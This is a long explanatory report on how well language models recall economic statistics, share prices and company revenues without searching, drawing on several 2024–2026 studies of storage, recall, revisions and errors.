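Rare topics remain hard even for the largest models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, which is still about twenty times the size of the largest model they tested.

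The formula may not apply to figures, which the team lists among the kinds of fact it did not test. A model asked for ten references on climate change can give the ten it recalls best, but a model asked for inflation in June 2023 has to recall that particular figure. References also have redundant parts, so a model can get the year wrong and still earn most of the credit, whereas one wrong digit in an inflation rate makes the whole answer wrong. The scores in the table are therefore probably too high for figures of comparable rarity.

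The study is observational, and all its topics were in English. It uses the number of published works as a stand-in for training data that nobody outside the companies can inspect. The lead author co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other authors compared its results with those of human reviewers, who agreed with the service 94% of the time.

### Stored facts that do not come out

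A model can fail to recall a fact even when it has stored it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original text up to the point where the fact appears and let it continue. That text did not contain the answer, and they had excluded facts that a model could easily guess. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions in several wordings, including reversed questions that give the answer and ask for the subject.

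By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered immediately. When the models could reason first, the share fell to 11–12%. Reasoning helped mostly with facts that the models had stored, so it seems to help them recall those facts more than it helps them work out facts they hadn't stored.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but it recalled them less often. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the stored facts, it directly recalled 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones.

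This seems to conflict with Li and with Smith and colleagues, who found that models still need more parameters to hold rare facts. The results probably differ because the teams define "rare" differently. Even a little-visited Wikipedia page comes from a source that developers value highly, and other sites copy it. Li's hardest questions include some about researchers whose papers have 10 to 50 citations. Calderon and colleagues also found that storage failures fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 23% in the largest, so size clearly mattered until the models had stored most of the facts tested.

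The test doesn't cover figures that change, because the team left out time-dependent facts. Its strict definition of recall also includes reversed questions that few users would ask, such as in which month inflation was 3.0%. But its storage test points to a problem for figures. A model might correctly complete "Inflation slowed in June to an annual rate of" within the original article and still miss the same number when a user asks for it in a short question without that context.

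### Why figures fare worse than names

Every text that mentions Dante's birthplace gives the same place, but to answer a question about monthly inflation, a model has to use the date to choose among hundreds of stored values.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how a date in the prompt affects the fact a model recalls, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer is Real Madrid, with the same prompt for 2020, where the right answer is Juventus. When they copied the model's internal state at the player's name from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt, Real Madrid became more likely and Juventus less likely, while the likelihood of clubs from other years hardly changed. This showed that the date had altered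 how the model represented Ronaldo before it reached the end of the sentence. The date also acted directly on the final step, through a second route.

The team also checked whether each model had a general adjustment for "2010" that would work for any subject. Such an adjustment reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so a model apparently has to learn most of the link between subject and date separately for each subject. If the same holds for statistics, which is conjecture, seeing many facts about June 2023 would do little to help a model recall that month's inflation rate. The experiment used only years, names and questions that the models had answered correctly, so it shows only how successful recall works.

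Language models seem to have more trouble with more precise dates. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) found that performance fell by 27% or more when a task required the exact day instead of the year. This matters for figures such as share prices, which must be matched to a day, and inflation rates, which must be matched to a month.

It is plausible that models lose facts that resemble many others, but the direct evidence is weak. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) sorted 14,267 questions by how many closely related ones the set contained. The model Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered all the questions with fewer than 50 close neighbours, but only 11% of those with more than 1,000. A perfect score is hard to believe for a model of that size unless the group was tiny. The questions with more neighbours may also have been harder because they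 covered more obscure subjects.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) gives somewhat better support. It taught a trained model one fact after another and then asked about the earlier ones. When the model could no longer answer correctly, the sentence stating the old fact still kept about 69% of the probability gain from training (measured on a logarithmic scale). The model had therefore retained much of what it learned about the old fact, but most of its wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. A similar process could make a model give a later inflation rate when asked for an earlier one, though ordinary training mixes old and new text, which should weaken the effect.

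#### Undated text

When a news report gives a figure for "June" or "last month", readers need the dateline to work out the full date, but a program that extracts text from web pages may discard the dateline along with the menus. *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models* (2021) notes that most documents on the web have either no timestamp or an unreliable one.

Developers could add dates to the training text. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) trained models on news text with the year attached, which improved their answers to questions about facts that change. The models also lost less of their older knowledge when the researchers later updated them with new articles. This is good evidence that missing dates contribute to errors about facts such as who holds an office. The study didn't test economic figures, but relative dates such as "last month" are presumably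 at least as harmful there.

#### Numbers as tokens

A popular explanation for numerical errors is that models process numbers as fragments. That description is partly true. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347, which is one token for the Llama 3 models and three for Gemma 2. According to the survey in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 also use tokens of several digits, while the Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models use single digits. So the price index of 305.109 for June 2023 would take three tokens in Llama 3 (305, the point and 109) and seven in Gemma 2.

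How a model splits numbers into tokens affects its arithmetic. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens gave better results, and *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found the same in small models trained from scratch. But recalling an index value requires no arithmetic, and none of these studies measured recall.

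Dates offer a closer test, since a model has to read the date to find the value. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, showed that a tokeniser can split "20250312" (12 March 2025) into "202", "503" and "12", which breaks up both the year and the month. Accuracy on unusual dates, such as historical ones, was up to 10 percentage points lower when the dates were heavily split. The models often pieced the fragments back together internally, and larger models did so at an earlier stage. A later study, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), found a strong negative correlation between splitting and accuracy in date arithmetic in Hausa (−0.97), but a weak one in English (−0.17). Splitting is therefore probably a minor cause of error when a question in English concerns a recent month.

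The way training penalises a wrong number may matter more. The standard penalty depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token. Suppose the correct figure is 3.0%. A model that favours 3.1% gets the same penalty as one that favours 3.9% if both give the final 0 the same probability, even though 3.1% is much closer. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) describes attempts by some researchers to use a penalty that grows with the numerical distance. It is not known whether this would improve recalled figures. Models often come close anyway, perhaps because neighbouring months tend to have similar values, so confusing them causes only a small error.

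#### Several published values for one period

Training text may contain all three official growth rates for the second quarter of 2022, and the training objective rewards predicting whichever one a document contains. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) argues that a model trained on conflicting text will either pick at random among similarly likely answers or give the most frequent one. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) similarly predicts that facts that change over time leave several competing answers in a model.

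Models have some ability to sort true statements from false ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A model with 86 million parameters favored the right answer 59% of the time when the wrong answers were random. Right answers follow common rules, so a model can learn them more compactly than unrelated mistakes. Revised growth rates lack this advantage because there is no rule a model could use to derive the revised value from the rest of the text.

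Style also does little to help a model choose the revised estimate over the first, because both come from the same statistical agency in the same formal prose. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that models faced with conflicting statements tend to adopt the one in formal, correctly spelled text. That tendency would help against a rumour on a forum.

The first estimate probably appears more often in web text than later revisions. Newspapers report it on the day it is released, while a revision two years later gets little coverage outside specialist publications. This is a guess, since none of these studies counted how often each version appears, but it is broadly consistent with the signs of blending that Crane and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's growth rates.

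### Thirty years of share prices

A rough calculation shows which step in the chain is likely to limit recall of figures the most. Suppose a model had to recall the daily closing price of 5,000 stocks over 30 years. With 250 trading days a year, that is 5,000 × 30 × 250 = 37.5 million prices.

Fourteen bits can distinguish about 16,000 values, enough for every price up to about $164 in one-cent steps. Storing all 37.5 million prices at 14 bits each takes 525 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that requires about 260 million parameters, or 0.4% of Llama-3.3-70B. The true requirement is lower because a share's closing price is usually close to the previous day's.

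The share prices would fit in the model even under bad conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li's results imply that a model stores about 0.05 bits per parameter when each fact is seen only 100 times and there are seven parts of junk for each part of useful text. At that rate, the prices would need about 10 billion parameters, a seventh of that model's total. Real web text contains far more than seven parts of other material for every share price, so the loss could be larger, but the largest models also have many times more parameters. In a similar experiment, He and colleagues trained a model of 13 billion parameters on 46 million facts, and it retained most of them.

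Enough repetition is much harder to find. A sentence giving a company, a date and a price takes perhaps 20 tokens, so stating each of the 37.5 million prices 1,000 times would take 750 billion tokens. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Share prices would have to make up 5% of its training data. Ten mentions of each price would take only 0.05%, but ten is at the low end of what models need to learn a fact at all.

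Web text surely covers share prices unevenly, because journalists write mainly about large companies and days when prices jump or collapse. Most other closing prices probably appear only in tables on financial websites. Extraction programs may delete these tables, and duplicate removal may reduce the number of copies. A model might still retain a share's rough course, say one price a month, and interpolate for a particular day. That would take about a twentieth of the storage needed for daily prices and yield plausible figures that are usually wrong by a few per cent or more.

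A century of monthly headline inflation rates is 1,200 values at about 7.4 bits each, or roughly 9,000 bits, which would fit in 4,500 parameters. News reports, textbooks and bank newsletters repeat the recent rates many thousands of times in different words. If repetition limits recall more than capacity does, a model should recall headline inflation far better than daily share prices, even though it has ample room for both.

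## How accurately do models recall economic statistics and market prices?

In 2025, several teams tested recall by asking models for thousands of published figures without letting them search. The models recalled headline statistics better than the prices of ordinary shares, but two of the main studies report very different accuracy for the same statistics. All the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025.

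### Four US series since the 1940s

Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly values of four US series going back to the 1940s: growth in real GDP, growth in industrial production (the output of factories, mines and utilities), consumer price inflation and the unemployment rate. The two growth rates are changes from the previous quarter, expressed as annual rates. Inflation is the change in prices over four quarters, and unemployment is the average for the quarter.

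The prompt asked for the fully revised value and told the model to reason step by step. A second language model then extracted the final number from the written reply. The team asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. This table gives the RMSE of those averages in percentage points:

| Decade | GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
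| 1940s | 4.37 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 3.68 | 1.46 | 0.36 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 3.12 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 3.54 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 2.36 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.60 |

For the 2010s, the typical error in recalled unemployment rates was less than 0.1 percentage points, the smallest difference that BLS's published rates show. The typical error in GDP growth was about one percentage point, which is large for an economy that usually grows by two or three per cent a year.

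Errors are typically larger for a single answer than for an average of ten, because averaging removes most of the random variation. If Claude's answers about GDP growth varied as much for the 2010s as they did on average, a single answer would have had an RMSE of about 1.3 points, compared with 1.07 for the average of ten.

Some of the errors were mostly in one direction. The inflation rates Claude recalled for the decades before 1990 were often half a percentage point to a full point too high, and its GDP growth rates since the 1980s were about 0.3 points too high. Its growth rates for industrial production were too low before 2000 and somewhat too high afterwards.

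The errors are much larger for the early decades. The web probably holds less text about the economy in 1955 than in 2015, which would explain some of the difference. But the economy was also more volatile before the mid-1980s, so a model that recalled only the general trend would make larger errors for those years anyway. The study can't separate these two explanations.

### Why smooth series come out better

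In slides about the study, Crane and colleagues show one complete reply, about GDP growth in the last quarter of 1945. The reply mentions that the war ended in August, that output usually falls when factories return to peacetime production, and that pent-up consumer demand may have softened the fall. It then gives a range of −2% to −5%, rather than a recalled figure for the quarter, and ends with the midpoint, −3.5%, because the prompt required a single number.

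Estimating a figure from the average of nearby values works well when the series is smooth. Suppose unemployment in three successive quarters was 5.0%, 4.9% and 4.7%, and a model had retained only the average, 4.87%. Its answer for the middle quarter would be off by 0.03 percentage points. If GDP growth in the same quarters was 1.0%, 4.0% and 1.5%, the average would be 2.17% and the error for the middle quarter would be 1.83 points, although the model had retained just as much about growth as about unemployment.

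Claude's answers followed recessions and recoveries, but for 1990 to 2019 they missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP and nearly all of those in industrial production. The low errors for unemployment are therefore partly due to the fact that unemployment changes slowly. A persistence baseline, which repeats the previous value, would show how much this matters, but the team did not report one.

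### Errors just before the cutoff

Repetition probably also explains why Claude's errors doubled over the year before its cutoff. By April 2024, people had been writing about figures from 2019 for more than four years, but about figures from early 2024 for only weeks. If a model needs dozens of mentions to retain a fact, many recent figures will not have been mentioned often enough.

The measurement may exaggerate the increase. Each point on the study's error curve covers only six quarters, so a large error in one quarter can move it a lot. The last point also includes the second quarter of 2024, which Claude could only forecast because the figures did not exist when its training data ended.

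### Blends of first prints and revised values

The signs of blending in Claude's growth rates come from a regression. Crane and colleagues also ran it on answers to a second prompt, which asked for the first print instead of the revised value. These are the weights for 1980 to 2019:

| What the prompt asked for | Weight on first print | Weight on revised value |
|---|---|---|
| Revised value | 0.41 | 0.59 |
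| First print | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Suppose BEA first reported growth of 2.0% and later revised it to 3.0%. With these weights, a request for the revised value would produce 0.41 × 2.0 + 0.59 × 3.0, or about 2.6%, and a request for the first print would produce about 2.3%. Naming the version in the question therefore helps only a little, because the two answers differ by about a quarter of a point while the official figures differ by one point.

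The statistical evidence for blending is strong, though the effect on accuracy is modest. The revised value alone explains 71% of the variance in Claude's answers about revised growth, and adding the first print raises this to 74%. The weights are averages over 160 quarters, with ten answers for each, so they don't prove that any single answer fell between the two official figures. The regression would look much the same if Claude had given the first print for some quarters and the revised value for others.

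For the 2010s, Claude recalled first prints much more accurately than revised values, with an RMSE of 0.55 points against 1.07. This is probably because online news mostly reports the first print. For the 1980s and 1990s, before most news was online, Claude recalled first prints slightly less accurately than revised values.

### Blends of neighbouring quarters

A model could also mix the figure for one quarter with those for the quarters around it. This is harder to test, because growth in one quarter is related to growth in the next anyway. Crane and colleagues therefore looked only at the part of next quarter's growth that came as a surprise. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict growth for the coming quarter, and calculated two quantities:

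ε(t) = actual growth in quarter t − Claude's answer for quarter t

ω(t+1) = actual growth in quarter t+1 − the forecast that economists made for it in quarter t

For this test, the prompt asked for the first print and told Claude not to use data from later quarters. If Claude followed the instruction, its error ε should have nothing to do with the later surprise ω. If next quarter's figure leaked into the answer, an unexpectedly strong next quarter would raise the answer and make ε more negative. The table shows how much ε changed for each point of surprise:

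| Period | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–2024 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 1960–1989 | −0.11 | −0.27 (significant) |
| 1990–2024, without 2020 | −0.03 | −0.16 (significant) |

After controlling for growth in the current quarter and the two before it, and for the economists' forecast, an unexpected extra point of growth in the next quarter raised Claude's answer by 0.27 points in the earlier period and 0.16 in the later one. There was no significant effect in the full sample, and none in any period when the controls were left out. The full sample includes 2020, when output collapsed and rebounded, and those extreme quarters may hide a small effect.

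The team calls this evidence preliminary, which seems right, because if averaging across quarters were the main source of error, it should show up without controls. Claude might instead be predicting next quarter's growth better than the economists and using that prediction, though it would be strange for such an accurate prediction to make its figure for the current quarter wrong.

One of the controls gives more direct evidence that Claude flattens the series. In the later period, with the other variables held constant, an extra percentage point of actual growth in a quarter raised Claude's answer for that quarter by only about half a point. This is consistent with Claude falling back on the general trend, whether or not it also uses the next quarter's figure.

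### Release dates

Crane and colleagues also tested whether Claude could recall when statistics came out. They told Claude to assume it was 5pm on a given day and asked for the latest month with available data. They asked this ten times for each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, for 13 monthly series including consumer prices, retail sales and housing starts.

For each series, Claude's dates were usually right or off by a few days. Consumer prices had the most premature answers, though most of the ten answers for that series named unreleased data on fewer than 7% of days. But across all 13 series, at least one series had a premature answer on 20.2% of days. If the errors were independent, a rate of 1.7% for each series would be enough to produce that figure.

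Many of the mistakes were reasonable. For example, Claude's answers treated the December 2014 employment report as already available in the first days of January 2015. The report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, but that one came out a week later, on 9 January.

The opposite mistake, naming an old release when a newer one was out, was more common. In some replies, Claude said it was being conservative, although the prompt hadn't asked for that. The team then told it to name the newer release whenever it was at least 51% sure. This instruction made the answers more accurate for construction spending but less accurate for consumer prices, where it mainly replaced stale answers with premature ones.

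### GPT-4o on statistics since 1990

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, report much better recall. They tested the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, on figures from January 1990 to September 2023. Their prompt asked for a "best estimate" as a bare number, plus a confidence rating, and they set the temperature to zero. They asked Llama-3.1-70B the same questions. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, and its last column shows the error from always answering with the long-run average.

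| Series | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (quarterly) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 1.93 |
| Inflation (monthly) | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1.13 |
| Unemployment (monthly) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.34 |
| 10-year US government bond yield | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1.62 |

GPT-4o's answers for the unemployment rate were off by only 0.03 percentage points on average, but BLS publishes the rate in steps of 0.1. If every wrong answer missed by one step, about three answers in ten were wrong. The answers moved in the right direction from one month to the next only 83% of the time. Some of the wrong answers may match the rate as first published, since the researchers compared them with a database that normally holds revised rates.

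GPT-4o's answers for payrolls, the monthly change in the number of US jobs, were off by 66% on average over the full period. This measure can make recall look worse than it is, because percentage errors become very large when the true figure is close to zero. If the economy added 10,000 jobs and the model answers 30,000, the error is 200%, but the same miss of 20,000 jobs is an error of only 10% when the economy added 200,000. Always answering with the average would have given an error of 188%, so GPT-4o had clearly retained a good deal. It was also right in 94% of months about whether job growth was higher or lower than the month before.

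Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for the first print of monthly payrolls, the number that appears in headlines on the day of release. Over the 108 months from October 2014 to September 2023, the average error was 0.00% after rounding, even though the period includes the pandemic, when monthly job figures swung by millions. Volatility therefore does not in itself make a series hard to recall, but it matters when a model has not retained the exact figure and estimates it from the trend.

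Errors were also lower in the recent period for the other two series in this test, falling from 3.9% to 1.1% for housing starts and from 6.7% to 0.3% for the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility.

### Daily closes of the stock market

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for the closing values of three US stock indices on each of 8,488 trading days. The average error was 0.53% for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, 0.61% for the S&P 500 and 1.80% for the Nasdaq Composite.

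An error of 0.61% in a recalled index level can reverse the sign of an ordinary day's move, depending on the error for the day before. At an index level of 4,000, such an error is about 24 points. If the S&P 500 closed at 4,000 on Monday and 4,016 on Tuesday, it rose 0.4%. A model that recalls Monday's close correctly but is 24 points too low for Tuesday gives 3,992, which turns the rise into a fall of 0.2%. If it is 24 points too low on both days, it gives 3,976 and 3,992, which is still a rise.

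GPT-4o's closing values for the S&P 500 moved in the right direction on 81% of days. Always answering "up" would have been right on about 54%. But neither the 0.61% nor the 81% describes any particular period well, because accuracy changed enormously over time:

| Period | Average error | Days with the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 1.39% | 59% |
| 2000–2008 | 0.67% | 74% |
| 2009–2015 | 0.05% | 97% |
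| 2016–2023 | 0.03% | 98% |

For these four results, GPT-4o was also prompted to ignore later data. That seems to have made little difference here, since the errors, weighted by number of days, again average 0.61%.

The S&P 500 first closed above 4,000 in 2021. GPT-4o's typical error for those years was about one point, so an error of 24 points at that level would have been very unusual. In the early 1990s the index stood at around 400, so an error of 1.39% was between five and six points. The index moved less than that on most days, so GPT-4o's answers for the 1990s gave the right direction little more often than always answering "up" would have.

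A model can also achieve a low average error without recall, by guessing a value close to the last one it was given. When the prompt included the S&P 500's closing values for the previous two days, GPT-4o's error for dates before its cutoff fell only slightly, from 0.61% to 0.50%. The same prompt produced an error of 0.64% for dates after the cutoff, which the model could not have recalled. The gap was larger for whether the index rose or fell, which GPT-4o got right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after it.

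When asked for monthly returns on the S&P 500 instead of index levels, GPT-4o got the direction right in 85% of months, but its errors were about the same size before and after its knowledge cutoff. A model can apparently recall an index's level on many dates and still give poor answers about the change between them.

### Answers for dates after the cutoff

Lopez-Lira and colleagues extended their questions to February 2025, well past GPT-4o's training cutoff. GPT-4o still gave a closing value for the S&P 500 for 292 of 354 trading days, or 82%. These values were off by 17% on average, which is about 840 points at an index level of 5,000. Nearly all were too low because the market had risen since the training data ended. The direction of change was right for 46% of days.

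GPT-4o gave inflation and unemployment figures for all 17 months. Its average error was 0.38 percentage points for inflation and 0.26 for unemployment, roughly ten times as large as before the cutoff. For payrolls, the average error was 97%. An unemployment rate that is wrong by a quarter of a point still looks plausible, so a user would have no reason to doubt it.

The prompt encouraged these answers. For dates after the cutoff, it falsely stated that GPT-4o's training data ran to the end of 2025. The results show how inaccurate the model's figures are when it gives them, but not how often a chatbot would give them in ordinary use.

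### Prices of single shares

Accuracy varied much more for individual companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the month-end share prices of seven large technology companies, going back to 1990 or to the company's first listing. The average error was 0.4% for Meta and 1.8% for Google's parent company Alphabet, but 24% for Nvidia, 27% for Microsoft and 36% for Apple. In a sample of other US companies for 2014 to 2023, the average error ranged from 3% for the largest fifth of companies to 15% for the smallest fifth.

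The model recalls Meta's share price almost perfectly but Apple's badly. The team points to Apple's longer price history, since the model recalls older prices less well. Share splits probably explain much of the difference too. In a split, a company replaces each share with several cheaper ones. Apple's seven-for-one split in June 2014 cut its share price from about $645 to about $92. Many financial websites then divide all earlier prices by seven to keep the chart continuous, so two different closing prices for the same day appear online.

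Three details support this explanation. Meta did not split its shares in the period tested, while Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia did so several times. GPT-4o's answers for those three were too low on average, as they would be if it often gave adjusted prices and the team compared them with prices as traded. And when the prompt included the two previous month-end prices, which show whether the question is about adjusted or traded prices, the error fell from 36% to 6% for Apple but did not fall for Meta. This last detail is weaker evidence, because the earlier prices would also help a model that had forgotten the price level.

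In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's prices for Apple jumped erratically for dates before mid-2020 but followed the true price closely after 2021. Apple's four-for-one share split in August 2020 may explain the change, although the team did not mention it and older prices may be harder to recall for other reasons.

Liu and colleagues asked three models for the daily closing share prices of six large technology companies over 251 trading days between September 2022 and September 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) was correct for 88% of them, GPT-4o for 79% and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 53%. Accuracy also varied by company. GPT-4o was right about Apple on 218 days on average and about Microsoft on 179. The team does not state how close a price had to be to count as correct, so these percentages are hard to compare with other results.

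In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok-3 on FinLeak-Bench, their set of 2,000 questions about financial markets between January 2022 and June 2023. The average score for questions about prices was 85.37%, using a scoring rule given in the paper.

The 85.37% score includes credit for approximate answers, so it is not the share of exact ones. A price earns one point if it is within 1% of the true value and half a point if it is within 3%. For Nvidia's closing price of $229.73 on 15 March 2022, any answer from $227.43 to $232.03 earns the full point. The share of answers within 1% could be anywhere from 71%, if all the others were within 3%, to 85%, if the others earned nothing.

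A stock split can also make a correct answer to the Nvidia question look wrong. Nvidia split its shares ten-for-one in June 2024, so a website that adjusts for splits now gives about $22.97 for that day, and a model that gave this price would score zero.

Scores were higher on the other questions in FinLeak-Bench, but the grading was less strict. The score was 90% on questions about trends, where a model earns half a point for the direction alone. It was 93% on questions about the effect of an event. One of these is how Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter affected Tesla's share price, and an answer must mention a fall of more than 15% and give a plausible reason to earn a full point. These scores are consistent with GPT-4o's very low errors for the S&P 500 in the same years. They can't be generalized to the 1990s or to small companies, because Li and colleagues chose a recent period and mostly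 asked about well-known companies and events.

### Why the two main studies disagree

For GDP growth, Crane and colleagues found a typical error of about one percentage point even in the best decade, while Lopez-Lira and colleagues found 0.15 points over more than thirty years. Part of the gap arises because the first study used root mean square error (RMSE) and the second used mean absolute error. RMSE is always at least as large, but for errors that follow a bell curve it is only about 25% larger. The difference in period doesn't explain the rest, since the gap remains in the decades both studies cover.

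The two teams also asked for different figures, with Crane and colleagues asking for revised growth in their main test and the other team asking for growth as first published. When Crane and colleagues asked for the first published figures, Claude's RMSE for the 2010s fell to 0.55 points. That corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 0.44, still three times GPT-4o's.

Monthly inflation and unemployment figures are probably easier for models to recall than quarterly averages. News reports give the unemployment rate for June, but rarely the average for April to June. GPT-4o was asked for monthly figures and had to recall a number that appears in thousands of articles, whereas Claude was asked for quarterly ones and had to combine three monthly figures or estimate the result.

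The prompts may also have contributed. One told the model to reason step by step, and the other asked for only a number. In the reply about 1945, Claude reasoned its way to an estimate from general history, and it may have done the same for quarters whose exact figures it had retained. But Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning usually helps models recall facts, so it is unclear whether the instruction to reason helped or hurt. Wording certainly affects accuracy. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o to "forecast" past closing values of the S&P 500 instead of asking what they were, its average error rose from 0.61% to 2.76%.

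The choice of model also makes a large difference. On much the same questions, Llama-3.1-70B's average error was three times GPT-4o's for GDP growth and about ten times for inflation. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't seem to be worse than GPT-4o at recalling figures in general, since a slightly later version recalled more share prices than GPT-4o in Liu and colleagues' test. To separate the effects of the prompt and the model, someone would have to run both prompts on both models.

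Someone who wants the current official figure for GDP growth can rely on even GPT-4o less than its accuracy suggests, because statistical agencies revise their first estimates. A model that recalled every first estimate perfectly would still differ from the current figure by 1.3 percentage points on average.

Newer models may do better on all of these tests, but their greater general ability is not a good reason to assume so. In Li's tests of open models, newer models did not store a greater number of obscure facts than older ones of the same size. A later training cutoff should improve recall of figures from 2022 and 2023, because people have had more time to write about them. It would do little to improve recall of stock market figures from the 1990s, unless developers train on more text from or about that period.

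## Which companies, places and years are recalled worst?

US inflation and the S&P 500 are among the most quoted figures in the world. Most figures get much less coverage, such as a small bank's revenue in 1995, the average July temperature in a mountain village or the birth rate in Chad. Models recall these much less reliably, and the gaps follow a fairly regular pattern across companies, places and years.

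### Revenues of US companies since 1980

Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, tested how well language models recall companies' annual revenues. They turned 197,011 revenue figures, for 17,621 companies on US stock exchanges from 1980 to 2022, into plain questions that each gave the company's name and the financial year. In February 2025 they put all the questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.

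An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true revenue, and as a hallucination if it was off by 10% or more. Replies without a number formed a third category.

Llama-3-70B gave the right revenue for 54.17% of companies when asked about 2017, but for only 6.32% when asked about 1995. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, has published the accounts of US public companies in a free online database since 1995. So a model can fail to recall a figure that has been on an official website for decades.

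The stock market included different companies in 1995 than in 2017, which could have distorted the comparison, so the team also looked at 430 companies with records for all 43 years. They found a similar improvement over time. All four models did somewhat worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020. Shah and colleagues do not explain this dip, but it resembles the rise in errors before the cutoff that Crane and colleagues found in economic statistics, and may have the same cause.

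The 10% margin is generous for a company with steady sales. If revenue rose from $10.0 billion in 2016 to $10.6 billion in 2017, a model that gave the 2016 figure for 2017 would be off by less than 6% and would still be marked correct. The true rate of recall for the exact year is therefore probably lower than 54%. When the team repeated the test on GPT-4o with margins of 5% and 20%, the differences between years and between large and small companies remained.

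The newer and larger models GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same trend over time on a sample of 8,600 questions. GPT-4.5 gave about as many correct answers as GPT-4o but hallucinated less about the most recent years.

### Company size and investor attention

Shah and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how a company's size affects recall. The method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance of a correct answer means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The regression compares companies within the same year and estimates how much the natural logarithm of the odds changes when market value is ten times larger.

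For correct answers by GPT-4o, the coefficient is 0.9209. Since e^0.9209 is about 2.5, ten times the market value multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.5. That raises a 20% chance to about 39%, because the new odds are 0.63. The same conversion for all four models gives these multipliers:

| Model | Odds of a correct answer | Odds of a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
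| Llama-3-70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

GPT-4o also tends to recall figures better for companies that get more attention from investors. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.3 times as high when the number of customers of the trading app Robinhood who owned a company's shares was one standard deviation higher. They were 1.08 times as high when views of the company's filings on the SEC's website were one standard deviation higher. Attention from professional investors, measured by unusually heavy reading and searching on Bloomberg terminals, made almost no difference. GPT-4o did slightly worse on companies with harder-to-read annual reports.

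The team tested each of these characteristics in a separate regression. Large companies have more shareholders and more readers, so the results for attention partly reflect size. They don't show whether chatbots would recall figures more accurately for a small company with a devoted following than for an obscure one of the same value.

The same pattern appears outside finance. Shah and colleagues also asked Llama-3-70B how many points Spanish football teams finished with in each season from 1980 to 2020, and counted answers within 5% as correct. The model did better on recent seasons and successful teams. In their regression, the odds of a correct answer for the team in twentieth place were about a third of those for the champions. The odds for a second-division team were about one twenty-third of those for a first-division team that finished in the same position.

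### How large companies draw more correct answers and more hallucinations

It seems contradictory that larger companies raise the odds of both correct answers and hallucinations. This is possible because replies without a number become rarer. The table below starts from invented shares for a small company and applies GPT-4o's two multipliers:

| GPT-4o's reply | Small company (invented) | Company worth ten times as much |
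|---|---|---|
| Correct within 10% | 20% | 39% |
| Wrong by 10% or more | 30% | 32% |
| No number | 50% | 29% |

In this example, the share of replies without a number is 21 percentage points lower for the large company than for the small one. The share of correct answers is 19 points higher, and the share of wrong answers is 2 points higher. Of the numbers given, 55% are correct for the large company and 40% for the small one. "More hallucinations" for large companies therefore doesn't mean that the figures models give for them are less reliable.

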